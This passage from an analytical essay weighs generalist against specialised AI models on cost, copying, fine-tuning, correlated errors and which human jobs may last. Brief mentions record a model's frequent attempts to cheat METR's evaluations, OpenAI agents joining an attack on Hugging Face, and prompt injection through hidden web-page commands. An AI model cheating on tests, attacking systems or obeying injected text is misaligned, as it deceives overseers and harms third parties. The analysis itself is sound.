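Their equation predicted the loss of three further runs well, including one with a model of 12.6 billion parameters, larger than any used to fit the equation. But it can't describe a switch from competition to help, because interference in the equation shrinks as models and data grow but never changes sign. All of the models were smaller than the 28 billion parameters at which the 2023 study predicted that speech and text would stop competing, although the two designs differ too much for a direct comparison of size. Both studies indicate that size reduces competition,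 but neither establishes how often it turns competition into help. Khandelwal and colleagues leave much larger models to future work.

The kind of data matters too. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, gave small models a picture of four digits and a recording of four digits. One of the answers was the last digit of the sum of a seen digit and a heard one, which required both the picture and the recording. Extra unmatched pictures and recordings never improved this answer, which began to improve only after about 2,900 matched pairs. The largest model tested had 210 million parameters, so the threshold may not carry over to large models, but the result suggests that more unmatched data alone won't teach a model to combine two skills.

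### Last year's level and this year's

If developers can make a model broader by making it larger, what matters to users is how much the larger model costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test scores with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

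Computing can get cheaper while the best score gets more expensive, because the last improvements take so much compute. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times more. On a test of very difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per run. The fall in price is least certain for programming, where the researchers had only 13 data points and couldn't rule out that prices had stayed the same.

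Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower fall in prices. He compared the list prices of all kinds of models with an estimate of their ability, instead of following the cheapest model at each level. The price per token for a given ability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range from about 10% to 59%, but it didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. He couldn't establish that the cost per completed task fell, because newer models often use more tokens for each task and his data on token use come from a single measurement. He notes that Emberson and Roodman, who followed the cheapest way to complete a task, estimated a thirteenfold fall every year since 2023. His data share too few models with theirs to test that estimate.

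The studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Prices may fall very quickly for a buyer who is happy with last year's quality and shops around, while a buyer who always chooses the newest model may pay more every year.

### The price of long tasks

Recent tests of AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps by running commands and checking the results, show how expensive the strongest models have become. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the average task took 262.5 calls to a model, 94 minutes of the model's time and an estimated $48.40. The cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the next strongest, at about a sixth of Astra's total cost.

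Every model in the test spent at least 83% of its budget on tasks it never solved. Astra spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. The price per attempt therefore understates the cost of a solved task, and an agent that gave up sooner on hopeless tasks might be much cheaper without being more capable.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares agents on long AI research and development tasks, counting the best of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 0.790 at an average of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50, less than a fifth of the price. GLM-5.2 cost twice as much as GPT-5.5, at $33.00, but scored only 0.757. LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower and cost only about $4. For many buyers, one of the cheaper models will be good enough.

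### When the cheaper model wins

Whether a cheaper model is good enough depends mostly on what a mistake costs. Suppose a general model succeeds at 95% of tasks and costs 10 cents per task, while a small specialised model succeeds at 92% and costs 0.2 cents. If a mistake costs E cents, the average cost per task is

- 10 + 0.05E for the general model
- 0.2 + 0.08E for the specialised model.

The two are equal when 9.8 = 0.03E, which gives E = 327 cents, or $3.27.

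| Cost of a mistake | General model, cost per task | Specialised model, cost per task | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 12.5 cents | 4.2 cents | Specialised |
| $3.27 | 26.3 cents | 26.3 cents | Equal |
| $20.00 | 110.0 cents | 160.2 cents | General |

The small model remains in use because mistakes do little harm in some tasks. A company sorting holiday photographs should use the small model, while one checking invoices worth thousands of dollars should use the large one. Goldfeder et al. similarly argue that users will neglect models too expensive for a given field.

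Hasan and his co-authors expect a different division, with specialised systems doing the high-stakes work and general models doing the broad, low-risk work. That would follow if the specialist were more accurate, as BloombergGPT was in finance before GPT-4. A specialist's role therefore depends on whether it is more accurate or cheaper. A larger general model threatens an advantage in accuracy more directly than one in price, because it can match the specialist's accuracy while remaining expensive.

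Falling prices shrink the range of tasks where the small model is the better choice. If both models became ten times cheaper, the larger model would become the better choice once a mistake cost more than 33 cents, instead of $3.27, because a saving of less than one cent makes up for very few mistakes. The range grows if the best general models become more expensive, as they have recently.

Speed also matters. Suppose the general model takes 20 seconds, the specialised one takes one second, and the user's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent per second. Waiting then adds 10 cents to the cost of the general model and half a cent to the cost of the specialised one, which puts the break-even point at $6.43. In a phone conversation, or on a machine that must stop before it injures someone, the slower model may be useless however accurate it is.

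### Small models inside agents

Small models could do much of an agent's work, because many of the steps are narrow and repetitive. An agent that handles refunds has to read an email, find the order number, look up the order, compare its date with the refund policy, decide, and write a reply. A small model could probably do everything except decide the unusual cases. If small models handled 80% of the calls at a fiftieth of the price, the cost of an average task would fall from $48.40 to about $10.50, assuming that all calls originally cost the same and the agent still succeeded as often.

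That last condition is the difficult one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a task succeeds only if every step does, and each step succeeds or fails independently. An AI that is right 95% of the time per step then completes ten steps in 60% of cases, and one that is right 92% of the time completes them in 43%. Halving the error per step roughly doubles the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. A three-point difference in accuracy per step therefore matters more in a long task than in a short one.

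It also changes the cost of a mistake. If one wrong step ruins a task on which the agent has already spent $40, the mistake costs far more than $3.27. The larger model is then worth its price even for an easy step. Real agents can notice and repair some errors, which weakens this argument against small models.

Checking the small model's work and passing its failures to the large one avoids this problem. With the same prices as before, and a check that catches every error, the average cost is 0.2 cents plus 8% of 10 cents, or one cent per task. Even if the large model can fix only half of the failures, 96% of the tasks come out right, which is more than the large model gets right alone, and the price is a tenth as high. The check itself can cost up to 9 cents per task before the saving disappears. Small models are therefore safest on tasks where the output is cheap to check. Software can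 easily check whether an order number exists, but checking whether a legal argument is sound may take as much skill as writing it.

Small models are not always specialised. Gundlach and colleagues found that models anyone can download and run made up much of the cheap and middle part of the Pareto front, and many of these are general models. OpenAI also sells small versions of its general models, such as GPT-5 mini and nano. The survival of small models shows that price matters, but it is weaker evidence that specialists survive.

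For most buyers, then, the trade-off between breadth and skill has become one between quality, price and speed. A user who can afford a larger model rarely has to accept worse work in one field to get good work in another. Developers still face the original trade-off, because they can get more out of a fixed budget by narrowing a model's training to the job, as they did for reading Portuguese documents.

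None of this gives people a niche, because small models keep theirs by being cheap. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and takes a minute per task costs 33 cents per task, more than three times as much as the general model and over 160 times as much as the small one. If she is right 99% of the time, she is the cheapest choice when a mistake costs more than about $5.80, but only until a general model matches her reliability.

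## Can one model be copied and fine-tuned into every role?

The clerk needed years of practice to be right 99% of the time, and when she retires her employer has to train someone else. A general model would have to reach her level only once. Its developer could then run it in every office that wanted it, and fine-tune other copies for other kinds of work.

### How fast copies spread

A surgeon or a patent lawyer takes well over a decade to train, and the skill dies with the person. A trained model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters can be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds. The available compute then limits how many copies can run.

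In the colonisation model, a weaker competitor survives on sites that the stronger one hasn't reached. Trades and workplaces are a little like those sites. With a death rate of 0.1, a stronger competitor that colonises at a rate of 4 leaves only 2.5% of the sites empty, and the weaker one needs a rate above 160, 40 times as high, to survive. People who need years to learn a new trade can't stay ahead of a competitor that fast.

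The ecological model exaggerates the danger in two ways. Its colonists need no resources to spread, but a running copy of an AI needs chips, so a shortage of compute can leave sites empty however quickly the file transfers. A firm also has to connect the AI to company records, test it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, which takes much longer than 80 seconds.

### How many copies run at once

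In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Covering these figures for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

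That number leaves out every agent working for a customer. It is also closer to a count of working agents than of stored copies, because chips that hold one copy of a model's parameters can process requests from many agents together.

The largest team of agents working on a single problem seems to be OpenAI's. The company announced in September that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days, according to *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. Noam Brown, who works on agent teams at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but the company hadn't checked because running thousands of agents is so expensive. He attributed less than 10% of the success to teamwork and most of it to the strength of the underlying model.

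Extra copies working on the same task get in each other's way. Economists describe this with a number, λ, between 0 and 1, where N agents produce N^λ times as much work as one agent in the same time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as economists find for teams of people.

| Agents on one task | Output if λ = 0.5 | Output if λ = 0.7 |
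|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

At these values, 10,000 agents use between 16 and 100 times as much compute per unit of work as a single agent. Tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fit this pattern. Going from one agent to ten produced the largest gain. A team of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up with more time. Researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found an exception in September, when teams outscored single agents on some tests even though the single agents had plenty of time. Understanding AI considers it an open question whether that result holds more widely.

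These limits matter less for most jobs than for mathematics. Ten thousand agents translating letters for 10,000 clients don't interfere with each other, so λ is close to 1. Copying is therefore most effective where the work comes in separate pieces, as in translation, bookkeeping and insurance claims.

### Copies make the same mistakes

Two copies of one model tend to misread the same invoices, whereas two clerks who trained in different offices usually misread different ones. Even models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to a second set of 14,042. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

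On the second set, the models matched 60% of the time. Guessing would match a third of the time, since each question had three wrong answers. On the first set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same basic design matched more often. After allowing for those similarities, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models still had more similar errors.

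Some of this agreement may not reflect a weakness of AI, since a tempting wrong answer would tempt people too. Both leaderboards also use a question set with known mistakes in its answer key. Two models that answer such a question correctly would be counted as making the same error, which would affect the most accurate models most. But the pattern also appears in a test on a different subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

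Taking a vote therefore helps much less than it would if the models' errors were independent. With independent errors, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would be right 99.6% of the time. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

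Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. To see what that does to an average forecast, let σ be the typical error of one forecaster and ρ the correlation between any two. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is then

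σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Forecasts averaged | Error if ρ = 0.2 | Error if ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

Averaging three people's forecasts would remove about a third of the error, while averaging the three models removes 8%. A hundred such models would be barely better than three. The comparison may be too harsh on the models, because the human figures come from other research and some sets of questions contain more surprises than others. When an event that everyone thought unlikely happens, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

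Shared errors also weaken the cheapest safeguard against mistakes, having one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, each grader gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong. If a second model also gets 30 of those wrong and makes the same mistake on 60% of the 30, 18 errors go unnoticed. A person who is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the model, would get about ten of the 50 wrong. If she made the same mistake as the model on a third of those, only three or four errors would go unnoticed.

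Someone less accurate than the AI can therefore still be useful as a checker. But she would also disagree with the model on 190 of the 950 invoices it got right, and somebody would have to settle each case. Her advantage lasts only until a developer builds a second model with sufficiently different errors, though the results on accurate models suggest that such differences won't arise by themselves.

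Errors that copies share can affect people outside the firms that use them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by every firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% were. Some of those applicants were presumably weak and would have done badly with human recruiters too, so we can't tell from the simulation how many rejections were mistakes.

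Copying also means that a fault rare in one model can occur many times across its copies. Anthropic screens its internal agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 out of more than a billion. Small quirks may also compound when agents interact, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The company found that agents work together well when one can use another like a tool, with clear requests and results, but coordinate badly as equals with separate goals. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Understanding AI describes the agents as "mostly clones" and warns that such teams may be prone to groupthink.

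### Clones and their parasites

Biologists have studied similar problems in organisms that copy themselves. Duckweeds mostly reproduce by budding, so all the duckweed in a pond can belong to a few clones, each a lineage of nearly identical plants. Biologists have two main explanations for how a clone copes with varied surroundings without mixing its genes with a partner's.

In the 1960s, the botanist Herbert Baker described weeds with a "general-purpose genotype", a set of genes that lets a plant grow tolerably in many places. Michael Lynch later extended the idea to asexual animals. Because conditions change, a clone that does well in only one set of conditions eventually dies out, so the clones that last should be generalists. Robert Vrijenhoek proposed instead that a sexual population contains many combinations of genes, and each new clone preserves one of them. Each clone then uses a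 narrow part of the ancestor's niche, but many clones together can cover most of it. Running the same general model in every office is like relying on one of Lynch's generalist clones, while fine-tuning a different copy for each office is like having many of Vrijenhoek's specialized ones.

Clones are especially vulnerable to parasites because a parasite that can infect one member of a clone can infect all of them, and the most common clone offers it the most hosts. In New Zealand lakes where sexual and clonal snails of one species live together, Curtis Lively and his colleagues found that parasitic worms tended to adapt to clones that had recently been common. Growers of export bananas relied on a single clone, the Gros Michel, until a soil fungus destroyed so many plantations that they switched to the Cavendish in the mid-twentieth century. The Cavendish is also a clone, and another strain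 of the fungus now threatens it.

The closest thing to a parasite for a copied model is a piece of text that makes it ignore its instructions, such as a command hidden in a web page. Text that works on one copy will usually work on every other copy. But developers can correct the fault in one copy and replace all the others within days, which no banana grower can do. Each vulnerability is therefore temporary, though new ones keep appearing as attackers find new faults. Until a fault is fixed, a firm that uses one model for everything may have nothing to fall back on. This is a reason to keep an alternative, which could be another company's model instead of a person.

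### Turning one copy into many specialists

Many organisms can develop in different ways from the same genes, which biologists call plasticity. In many ant species, for example, a larva's diet helps determine whether it becomes a queen or a worker. Developers can do something similar by fine-tuning copies of one model to work as a claims assessor, a translator and a programmer. Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how much of the model they change.

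In full fine-tuning, all of it can change. To make a claims assessor, a developer would:

1. copy the general model and collect several thousand claims with experienced assessors' decisions
2. run a batch of claims through the copy and measure how far its output is from those decisions
3. calculate, for every parameter, which direction of change would reduce the error
4. change all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeat with the next batch.

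Fine-tuning a full copy of a model produces another model of the same size. If the original has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, every specialist needs another 16 gigabytes of storage, and a hundred specialists need 1,600.

A cheaper method leaves the original alone and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the best-known version, low-rank adaptation, in 2021. A model keeps most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million. The developer freezes W and trains two thin tables instead, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a table of the original size, and the specialist uses

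W + BA.

The two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. If every table in the 8-billion-parameter model had an adapter of this relative size, each specialist's adapters would take up about 63 megabytes. A hundred specialists and the original model they share would fit into about 22 gigabytes. Switching adapters would let the same chips assess a claim and then translate a letter. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

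The drawback is that the adapter can change the original only in a limited number of ways, because every column of BA is a mixture of the same eight columns. In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. The adapters usually learned less, but the adapted models kept more of their earlier abilities.

The remaining method, routing, keeps the specialists inside one model. A small part of the model, the router, selects a few groups of parameters, called experts, to process each token. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer that has them. The name "expert" is misleading, because nobody assigns the groups to subjects. Training determines which tokens each group processes, so the groups may or may not come to resemble specialists.

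Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, examined this by recording which experts five models used for text on medicine, law, mathematics and other fields. One of their measures is 0 if a model uses all its experts equally for a field, and rises as use concentrates on a few. Another compares a field with each of the others, scoring 0 if the model uses the experts in identical proportions for both and 1 if it uses none in common, and then averages the scores.

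| Model | Concentration, medicine | Separation, medicine | Concentration, law | Separation, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

If the first measure uses natural logarithms, a model would score 0.99 by spreading medical text evenly over only 37% of its experts, and 0.31 by spreading it evenly over only 73%. The Qwen model thus divides its work by field much more than DeepSeek-R1 does. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such division between text, images and audio in their smaller models, so the extent to which a general model contains its own specialists seems to depend on its design and training.

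Concentration and separation don't always rise together. When Qwen's developers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to reason at length, its concentration on medical text rose from 0.90 to 1.09, but the separation of ordinary programming from other fields fell from 0.54 to 0.41. Wang and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model for one field carries a greater risk of interference when its experts overlap more, as DeepSeek-R1's do. They also warn that specialised experts don't guarantee better answers.

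### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model can damage abilities it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the example of two tasks that share a single parameter, training on one task and then on the other alone raises the error on the first from 0 to 4, whereas training on both at once leaves it at 1. In a 1989 experiment, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits and then taught it to add two. The network soon lost most of its ability to add one.

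The evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh and two colleagues at Google found that models first trained on a large, varied body of data forgot much less than models trained from scratch, and that they forgot less as the models and the earlier data grew. In 2023, Yun Luo and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks and found that forgetting grew worse with size between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Even with 235 billion parameters, the teaching model InnoSpark lost 6.2 points of general ability when it was trained further for safety.

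Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing some of the old material into the new training, or by using an adapter. It's simpler to keep the original model. If a copy fine-tuned for insurance claims gets worse at French poetry, another copy of the original can handle the poems, and storing the extra model takes some disk space. Forgetting is a bigger problem when one job needs both abilities, as when a claim is written in Welsh and includes a photograph. In Ma and Narayanan's experiments, training a model on more pictures and more recordings separately didn't teach it to combine them.

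Forgetting also makes it harder for a model to learn on the job. In 2026, developers still usually freeze a model's parameters before release, so a model that handles claims for a year ends the year with the parameters it started with. Agents can save notes on what worked and load them before the next task, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and reading about a skill doesn't replace practising it. Updating the parameters continuously would risk forgetting and create thousands of slightly different models, each of which would need testing for new faults.

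A good employee therefore still has an advantage in work that depends on years of experience with one firm or one patient. But a copy can pass on what it learns more easily, since a useful note can go to every other copy on the same day. Developers can also train the next version on what the copies have recorded. Whether AI's weakness at gradual learning is lasting or temporary matters a great deal to people whose work relies on such learning.

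### How to divide a training budget

A developer who wants many specialists has to decide how much training they should share. Every token of shared training helps all of them a little. A token used to fine-tune one specialist helps only that one, but it may help more because it doesn't have to suit the others.

Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, worked out where to draw the line. The researchers, who work at Apple, sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by subject. They trained one model on everything, made 16 copies and trained each copy further on a single group. For a new question, a router picks the copy whose group is closest to it. If the shared stage uses D tokens and each copy gets D′ more, the total is

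D + 16 × D′.

Splitting the model into specialised copies becomes worthwhile when a token of specialised training improves its own copy more than 16 times as much as a token of shared training would. But a developer with a large budget shouldn't split as soon as this is true. A longer shared stage can still produce better specialists in the end, so the best time to split depends on how much training remains.

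A small experiment shows why overlap between the specialists matters. Researchers trained models with 12.9 million parameters to memorise two made-up phone books of 80,000 entries each. When the books were identical, splitting the model never helped. When they had half of their entries or none in common and training time was short, the models remembered most if the shared stage took 20% to 40% of the training budget. Without a split, they remembered almost nothing, because the two books together held more than one model of that size could store. The trade-off between the two tasks here comes from limited capacity, and copying the model gets around it.

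The best division for language models depended on their size. The table shows the two cases that the researchers tested with the same amount of compute, roughly enough to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens. The larger model's total and the figures for each copy are calculated from that amount.

| Parameters | Total tokens | Shared stage | Each of the 16 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
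| 1.3 billion | 720 billion | 340 billion | about 24 billion |
| 2.7 billion | about 350 billion | 220 billion | about 8 billion |

At both sizes, the specialists did 1.5% to 2% better on general question-answering tests than a single model of the same size that had used the whole budget on shared training. The 2.7-billion-parameter copies also did 0.6% better than a single model with 6.7 billion parameters, which takes more than twice as much compute for each answer, but the smaller copies did not match that model. In five specialised fields, the smaller copies predicted text about 9% better on average than the single model of their size, with the largest gains in law and scientific papers.

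The gains are modest, and the researchers split no model larger than 2.7 billion parameters. Larger models needed more shared training before splitting helped at all, so the method may help the largest general models less unless their training budgets are also much larger. Choosing the right copy also matters, though less after longer shared training. When the researchers kept only two specialists for each test, scores fell by about one percentage point after 10 billion tokens of shared training and by about half a point after 120 billion.

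The most important result for people's work is probably that each additional specialist needs little extra training. Each copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 24 billion tokens of its own, about 3% of the total budget. Once the shared model exists, a seventeenth specialist needs about the same number. The researchers note that a copy can also learn from private data that the shared model never sees, so a hospital or a law firm could train one on its own records. This works only if there are records, and there often aren't any for skills that nobody writes down.

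### One generalist or many specialists?

An ecologist who counted each fine-tuned copy separately would probably see many specialists, since each does well on a narrow range of work and may do badly elsewhere. A firm that buys translation, bookkeeping and legal research from one company would see a single generalist. Ant colonies are similarly hard to classify, because workers may specialise in foraging or nursing while the colony as a whole does everything.

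Whether a model and its fine-tuned copies count as one system or many specialists matters for the theory of trade-offs. If they count as many, they are no exception to the rule that a single system can't be best at everything, because no single copy is. Dividing the work among copies avoids much of the loss of quality, but it requires more storage and training, and it leads to routing mistakes and poor results on jobs that combine several fields. All the copies also inherit any errors in the original model.

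Whether the fine-tuned copies count as one model or many makes little difference to a translator. She loses her clients if a system provides translations they like as well for less money, whether or not it can also keep accounts. Similarly, an animal starves if competitors eat all its food, whether they are generalists or better specialists.

The shared model can even threaten trades too small to attract a specialist of their own, because income from other trades supports it, as food B supported the generalist in the two-food model. Suppose that training a general model costs $100 million, fine-tuning a copy costs $50,000, and clients pay $500,000 a year for legal translation from Icelandic. Nobody would build a model from scratch for that market. But if other customers have already paid for the general model, a developer who wins half of the Icelandic work earns back the cost of the copy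 in about ten weeks, not counting the cost of running it.

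## Which human roles rest on a lasting limit of AI, and which on a delay?

If even small trades are exposed to AI, people can keep their jobs only by doing work that AI can't do well enough or that customers won't accept from it. The usual candidates are physical work, checking what AI produces and taking responsibility for it, jobs whose steps depend on each other, and services that people buy because a person provides them.

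For each role, we can ask whether more compute, data or copies would bring AI up to the human level, and whether that would make it worse at something else. AI's weakness is a trade-off rather than a delay only if both answers are yes. Even then, people are safe in the role only if developers can't put the conflicting abilities into separate copies. They can do this with insurance claims and French poetry, for example.

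### How much paid work AI does unaided

The most direct measurement is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025. It contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating a one-minute advertisement. According to Scale AI, the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

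In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored under 3%. The newer results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates Fable 5's result to July 2026 and gives it as 16.1%. According to The Decoder, that was the first published figure, from when judges had scored only 218 of the 240 projects. Better equipment probably explains part of the rise. The researchers gave the newest models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the first one's drafts. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after the test, so the best rate today is probably higher.

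We can't tell from the automation rate whether AI was cheaper. The researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had always spent the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, nearly five times the median price of a project. Its average spending must have been lower, because the researchers set the limit so that most projects would finish within it. But a client would also have to work out which attempts had succeeded, and only about one in six did.

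AI's success on the index was no lower for projects that take people longer. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at quicker jobs such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game. Their failures seem to come from a lack of particular skills rather than from the length of the work.

Task length matters more in programming. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An employer would care more about the length it completes 80% of the time. If every extra hour carries the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes 12-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete four-hour tasks about 80% of the time.

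Even the basic measurement has become difficult. METR (June 2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication. Employers have a similar problem when work only looks finished.

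AI does better on tasks whose outcomes are easy to verify. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional tasks, with a pass rate of 45.9% on 122 tasks. That score is higher than on the Remote Labor Index, but the tasks and models differ, so verifiability may not be the reason.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, including OpenAI's GDPval. They expect progress on these tests to come with real usefulness. But they warn that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients and work out what they want when the brief is vague.

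### Physical work

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this difference, known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this idea to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which enough compute can replace people at any essential task. In Bara's version, the amount of a task that gets done is

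L + Q/α,

where L is hours of human labour, Q is compute and α is the compute needed to replace one hour of labour. If Q_max is the most compute the world will ever have, an essential physical task stays at least partly human when

α × L > Q_max.

Suppose AI needs 100 units of compute to replace one hour of human roof repair, and the world needs 50 hours of this work. If the world can never have more than 3,000 units, AI can replace at most 30 of those hours, and people must do the other 20.

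In Bara's example, α is 10¹⁴ operations for an hour of mental work and 10²¹ for an hour of physical work. The workforce supplies a billion hours a year, and compute starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. Machines can then do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92.

Those dates depend too heavily on the starting figure to be forecasts. That figure is Bara's estimate of the world's AI capacity in 2025. Such figures normally count operations per second, and a year has about 32 million seconds, so a yearly total would be closer to 3 × 10²⁹. Bara correctly notes that putting everything on a yearly basis doesn't change the direction of his results, but it greatly changes the dates. A billion hours is also only a year's work for about 500,000 people. The table recalculates the date for physical work with other starting figures.

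| Compute in 2025 (operations a year) | Workers to replace | Yearly growth in compute | Years until compute can replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 500,000 | 22% | 92 |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 500,000 | 22% | 6 |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 billion | 22% | 44 |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 billion | 100% | 13 |

In every row, the human role in physical work rests only on a delay. That work stays human forever only if compute stops growing too soon or if α is infinite for some essential task. Bara assumes an infinite α to represent physical limits such as energy and the need to react in real time. But people do all of this work on a few meals a day, so physics doesn't make α infinite.

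Driving is an example of a delay in physical work. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless car that could cross 142 miles of desert, and the best entry covered about seven. By 2020, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix without a driver. Engineers closed that gap with better sensors, more data and more compute. But a driving system only has to steer, brake and accelerate, while a plumber has to crawl under a sink and feel whether a joint is tight.

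Robots face trade-offs. A robot hand strong enough to lift an engine block would probably be clumsy with a watch spring, much as a lizard's jaw can't suit both large and small ants. These trade-offs don't protect people in particular, because a factory can buy a robot for each task. The human hand is a generalist that lifts less than a crane and places parts less precisely than a machine tool. People have the advantage in jobs that need many kinds of movement in a cramped or unfamiliar place, where switching between specialised machines would take too long.

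Robots also spread more slowly than software. Every robot can receive the same new skill overnight, but somebody has to build, deliver and repair each machine. A plumber may therefore keep her work for years after a robot is first able to do it.

### Checking AI and answering for it

The judges of the Remote Labor Index have a job because so much of the AI's work is unacceptable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking of this kind to become the main limit on the economy as AI makes everything else cheap. In their model, checking a task costs

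w × t/S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time until a mistake comes to light, and S is her experience. A faulty line of code may fail within milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to show. If the result of one task takes a thousand times as long to appear as the result of another, it costs the same expert a thousand times as much to check. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee the result. But if an expert with twice the experience also earns twice the wage, there is no saving.

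By contrast, the cost of automating a task falls as compute and recorded knowledge grow. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of task.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI does the work and people check it | Firms are tempted to use AI unchecked |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work | People do the work, and its quality is hard to judge |

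Checkers find work mainly where AI is cheap and checking is affordable. Where checking is too expensive, a firm may skip it, especially if someone else suffers from the mistakes. A shortage of good checkers therefore doesn't guarantee that firms will hire any.

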